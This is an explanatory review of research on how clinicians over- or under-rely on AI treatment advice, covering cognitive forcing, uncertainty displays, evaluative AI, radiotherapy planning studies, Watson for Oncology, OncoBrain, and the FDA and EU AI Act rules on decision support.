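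As in the invented chemotherapy example, the net effect depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, forcing would produce more correct answers when the model was right less than about 79% of the time, and fewer when it was right more often. The 79% figure is very uncertain because it depends on small differences. But the more accurate a hospital's model is, the more the hospital has to lose by making clinicians skeptical of all its recommendations.

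The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed the advice immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. Among these participants, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The evidence that forcing widens the gap between the groups is mixed.

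*If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a similar experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which 19 radiologists read X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, and others saw them after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful, but took no longer. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues regard this as under-reliance, because experts who decide first use advice less even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

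Deciding first would also give a hospital the record of unaided decisions that measures of appropriate reliance require.

### What ophthalmologists thought of the extra steps

Anchoring bias is the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives, and an on-screen recommendation can act as an anchor. *If I Had All the Time in the World* studied this bias at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, where ophthalmologists screen diabetic patients for damage to the retina. The hospital's software marks each image green if it finds no lesions, and yellow or red if it finds some.

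The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists and watched three of them at work for about four hours each. When all of a patient's images were green, the doctors spent roughly 5 seconds on each one instead of 15. Even a doctor who was otherwise critical of the software sped up. The faster pace saves about 100 seconds on a patient with ten images, but gives the doctor less chance to notice what the software missed. One doctor remembered a green image that contained a large tumor, which the software had not been trained to detect.

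The researchers then built a prototype with three countermeasures and showed it to six ophthalmologists:

- The software hid its labels until the doctor had entered a diagnosis.
- A doctor who found an abnormality had to write down the reasons before seeing the AI's assessment.
- If the doctor found nothing but the AI did, the software showed the AI's finding and let the doctor reconsider.

Doctors who used the colors to get a quick overview did not want to lose them. One said that without them she would have to analyze every image as if it were new. Several saw the written reasons as extra work that repeated what they already put in the patient's record. Four of the six thought the third countermeasure would be the most useful for catching things they had missed, although several felt the software would be fact-checking them. One doctor, who had a low opinion of the software, compared this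 to a janitor lecturing an executive.

Half of the doctors expected the countermeasures to make diagnoses more accurate but slower, and one of them said that with unlimited time, "this would be the optimal way to do it." The other half doubted that their diagnoses could get any more accurate. The researchers did not measure whether the prototype improved anyone's diagnoses.

The prototype also had a weakness. When neither the doctor nor the AI found anything, a banner confirmed that the AI had found no lesions. The researchers included the banner because doctors found such agreement reassuring, but it would also have falsely reassured a doctor who had missed a tumor.

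The added time may be the main obstacle. A 30-second wait is long for a doctor who spends 50 seconds on all ten images. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) suggest that time pressure may worsen both automation bias and anchoring in pathology. If so, clinicians would most need these countermeasures when they are too rushed to have much patience for them. Training would take no time at the point of decision, but in a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, medical students who learned cognitive forcing strategies made no fewer diagnostic errors than other students.

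*If I Had All the Time in the World* recommends using the countermeasures only occasionally. Buçinca and colleagues would use cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where they predict it will substantially improve the decision. This seems sensible for treatment recommendations, but the software would need a way to identify those cases. For example, a warning that a patient is unusual could trigger the extra step, though such warnings miss some bad advice.

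### Showing uncertainty and suggesting a test

Buçinca and colleagues also showed some participants a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure, along with its immediate advice and explanation. These participants did not do significantly better than those who saw only the advice and explanation. But *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance on a language model. The way a system expresses uncertainty may therefore matter, though neither experiment involved treatment decisions.

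Clinicians also can't learn from a confidence score what to do about the uncertainty. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed SepsisLab, a system that suggests which laboratory test to order next.

The researchers first interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the sepsis score built into Epic, a widely used electronic record system. All six had come to ignore it. They complained of false alarms and of alerts that came after they had already started treatment. One physician estimated that following the tool would make the emergency department three to four hours slower than relying on its own doctors. The score also didn't suggest a next step. Epic had a feature-attribution display, but it was so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it.

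SepsisLab predicts a patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours and draws a band of uncertainty around the prediction. Unlike DITTO's band, which comes from switching parts of the network off, this one comes from missing test results. The software fills in the missing results with plausible values many times and measures how much the prediction varies. It then estimates how much each test would reduce that variation:

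$$\text{expected reduction for test } i = U - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_{i,k}$$

Here $U$ is the current uncertainty, and $U_{i,k}$ is the uncertainty that would remain if test $i$ returned the $k$th of $K$ possible results. The software uses 500 possible results for each test and lists the five tests with the largest expected reductions in uncertainty. A clinician can click one or more of these tests to see how the band would probably narrow.

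On past patients' records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 without any laboratory results and 0.90 with all of them. When the software chose which results to add, the model reached 0.89 with only 9.6% of them. The comparison doesn't include the same number of results chosen by doctors or at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the software's selection.

The same six clinicians then tried SepsisLab on ten patients' records in sessions of about 30 minutes. They all liked the test suggestions, though one warned against showing too much information at once. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the clinicians made better decisions or rejected wrong predictions.

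The design could also create new forms of over-reliance. One physician said of the tests the model might recommend, "I will order those labs." Doctors would then be accepting tests without question instead of diagnoses, and tests also burden the patient. A test can also reduce the model's uncertainty without affecting treatment. Suppose a doctor treats any patient whose risk is above 20%. If the model estimates a risk between 50% and 90%, a test that narrows the range to between 65% and 75% doesn't change the doctor's decision. SepsisLab ranks tests by how much they reduce uncertainty, not by how likely they are to change the decision.

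A narrower band may also make a biased model look reliable. Zhang and colleagues chose this kind of band partly because earlier research had found that people trust it highly, although other ways of drawing uncertainty had led to more accurate judgments of risk. They argue that clinicians need only a sense of relative risk here. But high trust is an odd reason to choose a display that should warn people when to be careful.

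A prompt to order missing tests could still be useful in cancer treatment. For example, if a model uses kidney function and the result is missing, the prompt could prevent a dangerous choice of drug.

### Giving evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), proposed that decision-support software should usually show the evidence for and against each of several answers the user is considering, instead of recommending one answer and justifying it. He calls this evaluative AI. It goes further than the ranked treatments in the sepsis study, because a ranking still puts one option first. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better in some settings, such as when an organization makes decisions at scale.

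Le and colleagues built a version using a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a possible answer $h$ and a fact $x_i$, it is:

$$\text{weight}(h \mid x_i)=\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid h)}{P(x_i\mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that half of a hospital's past patients had chemotherapy, and that 60% of them had affected lymph nodes, compared with 20% of the others. Affected nodes then have a weight of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, in favor of chemotherapy. If 10% of the patients who had chemotherapy were over 75, compared with 20% of the others, being over 75 has a weight of −0.69. If the two facts are independent, a patient with both has a total weight of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the hospital's doctors would have given chemotherapy.

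Le and colleagues tested this approach on lay people, who used six features of a house to judge whether its price would be low, medium or high. One group saw a recommended price and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the recommended price. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation.

Across two experiments, participants who saw evidence on all three prices made better decisions than the other groups. They over-relied less than participants who saw the recommendation but under-relied slightly more, though still significantly less than the group whose recommendation was hidden. Hiding the recommendation therefore increased under-reliance here too, but by less when participants could compare all the options.

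Participants' written comments suggest that those who saw all the evidence paid more attention to it and less to their background knowledge. That probably helps someone who knows little about house prices, but it could harm a patient whose oncologist knows something important that is not in the model.

Patient records also have no equivalent of a house's sale price, so the weights in the chemotherapy example describe only what doctors tended to do, as does the percentage from DITTO's imitation model.

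The weights also omit how common each option was among past patients. A total of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance if half of them had chemotherapy, but an 83% chance if 76% did. If two facts overlap, as nodal spread and cancer stage do, adding their weights counts some of the same evidence twice.

Le and colleagues believed theirs was the first controlled comparison of this kind, but it did not involve clinicians. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to images of possible skin cancers in a web demonstration, showing evidence for and against each diagnosis. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, points out that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation, but suggests the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high and the decision-maker has time to explore. A tumor board, where specialists plan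 a patient's treatment together, might fit those conditions better than a busy ward.

Supporters also hope that evaluative AI will give people more control over the decision, but more control does not always prevent over-reliance. In Solomon's experiment with a fantasy baseball game, participants who believed they had customized the system's recommendations were more likely to follow its advice, whether or not it was accurate. Clinicians who choose which options to examine might likewise trust the resulting evidence too much.

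### Showing research literature

In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed showing clinicians research literature instead of the model's internal workings. This fits how doctors are trained to justify treatment. Sheng and colleagues also list literature among the things clinicians may need to judge a prediction. Unlike a feature-attribution chart, a trial or guideline is evidence about the treatment itself. A clinician can also check whether the patients in a trial resembled her own.

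The most relevant recent experiment was about fact-checking rather than medicine. Warren and colleagues asked 208 crowdworkers to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Participants saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or only a certainty score. All of them could click to read the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They named these documents as the most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, and whether it was certain or not.

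However, participants used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, although they turned to the documents if the explanation seemed flawed. A smooth summary of medical literature could similarly discourage a clinician from opening the paper, where she might find that the trial excluded patients like hers. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents, so readers who trust the AI too much may be the least likely to check the evidence.

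Warren and colleagues made the documents unusually easy to open. In an earlier study they cite, participants clicked on links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Over-reliance was still lower when answers included sources, perhaps because the names of the sources helped people judge how credible an answer was. In medicine, a famous journal's name could also affect how credible a recommendation seems, even if the paper doesn't support it.

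Reading the evidence also takes time. In a trial run of the fact-checking experiment, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then had participants choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and added a five-minute limit. An oncologist who read every paper behind a recommendation would be better informed, but the software would save her little work.

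### Making explanations cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. They think people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they gain from a correct answer, and accept the advice if checking doesn't seem worthwhile. They tested this in five studies with 731 lay people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time.

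In some conditions, the software highlighted the AI's route through the maze, which crossed a wall when the recommendation was wrong. Compared with the recommendation alone, the highlighted route did not measurably reduce over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but it did on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size without help takes a lot of effort, while following a highlighted line is much easier.

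The same route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance. Participants had to match each word to a step in the maze. When the software turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw that version, each with three wrong recommendations, so the true rate could be several percent. In another study, raising the payment for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

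This helps explain why clinicians in the antibiotic study rarely opened the explanations. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients and checking its explanation reveals half of those errors. A clinician would have to check 20 explanations, on average, to catch one error. That takes 20 minutes at a minute each, but less than two minutes at five seconds each. Clinicians have much stronger reasons than a 50-cent bonus to get the answer right, but checking takes time away from other patients.

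Speed helps only if the explanation can reveal the error. In the maze studies, the researchers made sure that every wrong recommendation came with a visibly impossible route, but a plausible mistake about chemotherapy has no such visible sign. The blue line is also limited because the software could draw it only if it had detected the error itself. Software can detect some treatment errors, such as recommending a drug that a recorded allergy rules out. It should then warn the clinician directly or withdraw the recommendation, instead of leaving her to find the conflict in a chart.

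## Evidence from cancer clinics and the rules on decision support

A bad choice for an invented patient harms nobody. In a study by McIntosh and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021, radiation oncologists at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto chose between computer-generated and human-made treatment plans, first for past patients and then for patients about to start treatment. They chose the computer-generated plans much less often when a patient was going to receive the treatment.

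### Radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer

All the patients needed radiation for prostate cancer, and the software planned how to deliver it. A radiotherapy plan sets the direction and strength of the beams so that the prostate receives the intended dose and the bladder and rectum receive as little as possible. A specialist normally designs each plan. *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an account by the hospital's parent network, UHN, reports that the software searched a database of 99 past patients for those whose scans and organ outlines most resembled the new patient's, and inferred a plan from those patients' plans.

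For each patient, the treating oncologist compared a plan from the software with one from a human planner, without knowing which was which. She judged whether each plan was clinically acceptable and chose one. In the simulated phase, the 50 patients had already had their treatment. In the live phase, the patients were about to start, and they would receive the plan she chose. Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, gives the results:

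| | Past patients | Patients about to start treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Software's plan chosen | 83% | 61% | 72% |

The share of software plans that oncologists chose fell by 22 percentage points (P = 0.02, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe). With about 50 patients in each phase, the 95% interval for that drop is roughly 5 to 39 points. The share judged acceptable fell by only 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. If oncologists chose only acceptable plans, about 16 of the 22 points came from software plans that they judged acceptable but rejected in favor of the human planner's.

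McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a change in how physicians perceived the software's plans. This is puzzling, because the oncologists didn't know which plans were the software's. They may have recognized its style, in which case the blinding failed. They may also have become more cautious with a real patient and preferred whichever plan looked more familiar. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes the software's plans as quantitatively superior, which makes it less likely that the human planners' work was better in the live phase.

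If the software's plans were better, oncologists relied on it too little when they rejected some of those plans in live care. But a plan can score better on measured doses without causing fewer side effects, so the oncologists may have had good reasons for some of their choices.

### What past and invented cases can miss

The drop suggests that clinicians responsible for real patients may follow less advice than clinicians did in the experiments on treatment choices, which used vignettes, past patients or a mannequin. The difference may not be 22 points in other settings, because the Toronto study covered one task at one hospital. The study also included no plans known to be wrong, so it is unclear whether the more cautious oncologists rejected more bad plans, more good ones, or both.

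Comparisons between displays may apply to clinical practice better than acceptance rates do. When an experiment shows clinicians advice with and without an explanation, the artificial setting affects both conditions. But an oncologist might open an explanation for a real patient that she would skip for an invented one, or skip it because the next patient is waiting. Only a study in a clinic can show which happens more often.

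A radiotherapy plan is also easier to check than a recommendation for chemotherapy, because the oncologist can see on the scan how much of the rectum would receive a high dose. This is close to the verification that Fok and Weld recommend, but oncologists still became more reluctant to choose the software's plans. The study compared finished plans and did not test an explanation, so it can't show whether one would have changed their minds.

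After the study, the hospital adopted the software for most of its prostate cancer patients. This wide use shows that oncologists accept the plans, but it does not show whether they rely on them appropriately. Building the software took about six months, and persuading the staff to accept it took more than two years. The team consulted oncologists continuously and showed them how well the software's plans performed. UHN discloses that two of the developers receive royalties from a company that sells radiotherapy software.

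### Watson for Oncology and agreement with tumor boards

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries used in the 2010s, recommended treatments rather than radiation plans. IBM developed it with physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A clinician entered the patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). It also linked each treatment to supporting literature.

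Researchers mostly evaluated Watson by concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched a tumor board's decision. In a well-known study from Bengaluru, India, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) reported 93% concordance on 638 breast cancers, counting a match if the board's choice was in either the green or the orange group. The board had made some decisions up to two years before Watson's, so it reviewed the disagreements again, without seeing Watson's advice, to allow for changes in practice.

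A generous definition of a match can inflate the agreement rate. If a list had six treatments and marked four green or orange, a board choosing from it at random would match two-thirds of the time. The larger problem is that the board decided without Watson, so the study did not measure reliance on it.

Agreement also reveals little about the value of the advice. At 93% concordance, Watson's recommendations differed from the board's for about 45 patients. Following Watson could have changed the treatment only for those patients, and the concordance rate doesn't show which recommendations were right.

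A high rate can also hide dangerous errors. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson. In one test case, the patient had severe bleeding, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause hemorrhage.

### Treatment plans from newer systems

Newer systems use language models to write whole treatment plans. *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (Spiess, Zitu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one called OncoBrain, which searches guidelines, drug labels and research, then drafts a plan. One panel shows its sources, another sets out its reasoning step by step, and a third gives a safety score from 1 to 5.

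Twenty-seven clinicians completed 173 reviews of its plans, almost all for invented patients. A language model drafted the cases, and clinicians edited them to make them more realistic. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| | Subspecialist oncologists | Other physicians | Advanced practice providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched evidence and guidelines | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.70 |
| No safety or misinformation concerns | 4.80 | 4.40 | 4.60 |
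| Saved time | 5.00 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Would recommend to colleagues | 5.00 | 4.22 | 4.10 |

These ratings suggest that the plans usually looked sound to reviewers. They can't show whether clinicians would notice an unsound plan, because the researchers planted no errors and didn't record what clinicians would have done without OncoBrain. The five subspecialists gave the maximum score for time saved in all 50 of their reviews, although they were reviewing invented patients rather than doing ordinary clinic work. Some of the authors work for the company that makes OncoBrain.

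Some reviewers had serious doubts that the average scores don't show. In at least one review, a physician gave the lowest possible score for safety, and a minority of reviewers found citations that didn't match when they asked follow-up questions. A high safety score beside a plan could discourage clinicians from checking the sources, much as DITTO's thumbs-up could look like approval of a treatment.

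OncoBrain also uses a collection of expert treatment plans from a leading cancer center both to guide its drafts and to check them. If those experts share a mistaken habit, the check will probably miss it. A separate layer is meant to detect fabricated or unsafe statements, but a plan can recommend the worse treatment even if every statement in it is accurate.

In radiotherapy, more of the recent work has reached patients. ecancer's *Real-time AI-based radiotherapy planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* describes a system that lets the physician adjust the priority of each target before the software calculates a plan. The developers tested it prospectively at one hospital and say that this combination of automation and override "builds trust". That is plausible, but their evidence concerns plan quality, not trust. Doses to some less critical organs were also slightly higher in some cases.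 *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* likewise provides evidence about the plans, reporting that they fall within the range of variation between human investigators.

*Recent Trends of Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Oncology* reviews prospective studies, including one by Mashayekhi and colleagues in which decision support made practice in head and neck cancer more uniform. As in the experiment on radiation doses, more uniform practice is better only if the advice is good.

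*Digital twins in oncology* (Olawade, Oisakede and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are still few large prospective comparisons of twin-guided treatment with standard care. It describes a prostate cancer trial based on similar ideas, in which doctors stopped a drug when a blood marker had fallen by half and restarted it when the marker returned to its original level. A trial like this can show whether a treatment rule works, but not whether doctors can tell when the rule is wrong for a patient.

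None of these studies tested an explanation display on real treatment decisions in oncology. Such a trial would be difficult but possible. In *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic*, Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2022) describe deploying machine learning in a randomized study during radiation therapy. The trial could randomly assign oncologists to see recommendations with or without an explanation, record their first choices and have independent experts review the disagreements.

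### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted certain decision support systems in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance replaced a 2022 version in January 2026, with a minor correction later that month. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental. The guidance isn't binding, but the law itself sets four conditions for the exemption:

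- The software does not analyze medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as test results, guidelines and published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

FDA gives examples of software that does and does not qualify for the exemption. Software that creates a radiotherapy plan from a patient's scans is a device, so a system like the one in Toronto would not qualify. A ranked list of chemotherapy drugs can qualify if it is based on clinical studies and the software identifies the full reports, summarizes the strength of each study and shows which ones best match the patient. A similar list of depression treatments does not qualify if the clinician can't get the full reports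 or see which studies match the patient.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, method, data and test results in plain language. It also recommends showing the clinician relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected values. The agency warns against information overload and wants the most relevant information to come first. It doesn't require a particular type of chart. A feature-attribution chart could help clinicians see which variables influenced a recommendation, but it wouldn't show how the developer tested the model or on which patients.

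FDA also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. For this reason, software for time-critical decisions can't qualify, however clear its explanations are. National Law Review points out that many situations in health care could count as time-critical. Choosing chemotherapy for throat cancer usually allows more time, though clinicians in a busy clinic may still be rushed.

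One part of FDA's guidance fits less well with the evidence on interface changes. Software that offers a single treatment normally falls outside the exemption, but FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Oncologists often disagree about whether only one option is appropriate. Showing only one option also removes the comparison that helped people judging house prices.

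The FDA is separately considering how to regulate generative AI. Its discussion paper of August 18, 2026, open for comment until October 19, proposes judging such products partly as hospitals judge clinicians, by testing their competence. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether the risks differ when generalists rather than specialists use a product. That question matters for OncoBrain because its developers hope it will help community clinics, but subspecialists gave it the best ratings for time saved and overall value. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA may accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market and rely more on monitoring afterward.

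### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, quote Article 13 as requiring "sufficient transparency to enable users to interpret the system's output" and use it appropriately. They note that the Act does not specify how explainable a system must be. It requires developers to supply documentation and information, but not explanation tools.

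Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. This comes close to a definition of healthy skepticism, but designing a system to allow these things doesn't ensure that people will do them.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which included medical devices in the Act as originally passed.

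### The rules and what clinicians do

Both sets of rules depend partly on clinicians reviewing recommendations when they have the opportunity. They often don't, judging by the Danish ophthalmologists who sped up when the software found nothing and the clinicians who didn't know that Epic's sepsis score came with an explanation. The Toronto oncologists did examine the software's plans, but the study had them compare two plans for every patient. That comparison may have protected patients better than an optional explanation would have.

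Clinicians who review the basis of a recommendation may still miss an error. Abgrall and colleagues warn that clinicians seem less able to notice major errors in models that emphasize explainability, possibly because there is too much information to take in. In the antidepressant experiment, no explanation reliably protected participants from wrong advice.

This is a practical problem in the United States because software that meets all four conditions is exempt from FDA regulation as a device, so the clinician's own review partly replaces the agency's. If she doesn't do this review, a bad recommendation may reach the patient after only the developer and perhaps the hospital have tested the model. The information the FDA asks for is still useful, because a hospital can study the test results before buying the software, when it has more time than an oncologist has between appointments.

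The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software allows independent review. Developers could include recommendations known to be wrong in such a test and count how many clinicians reject them. The FDA's guidance does not include this step, so a developer could follow the guidance without learning whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes.
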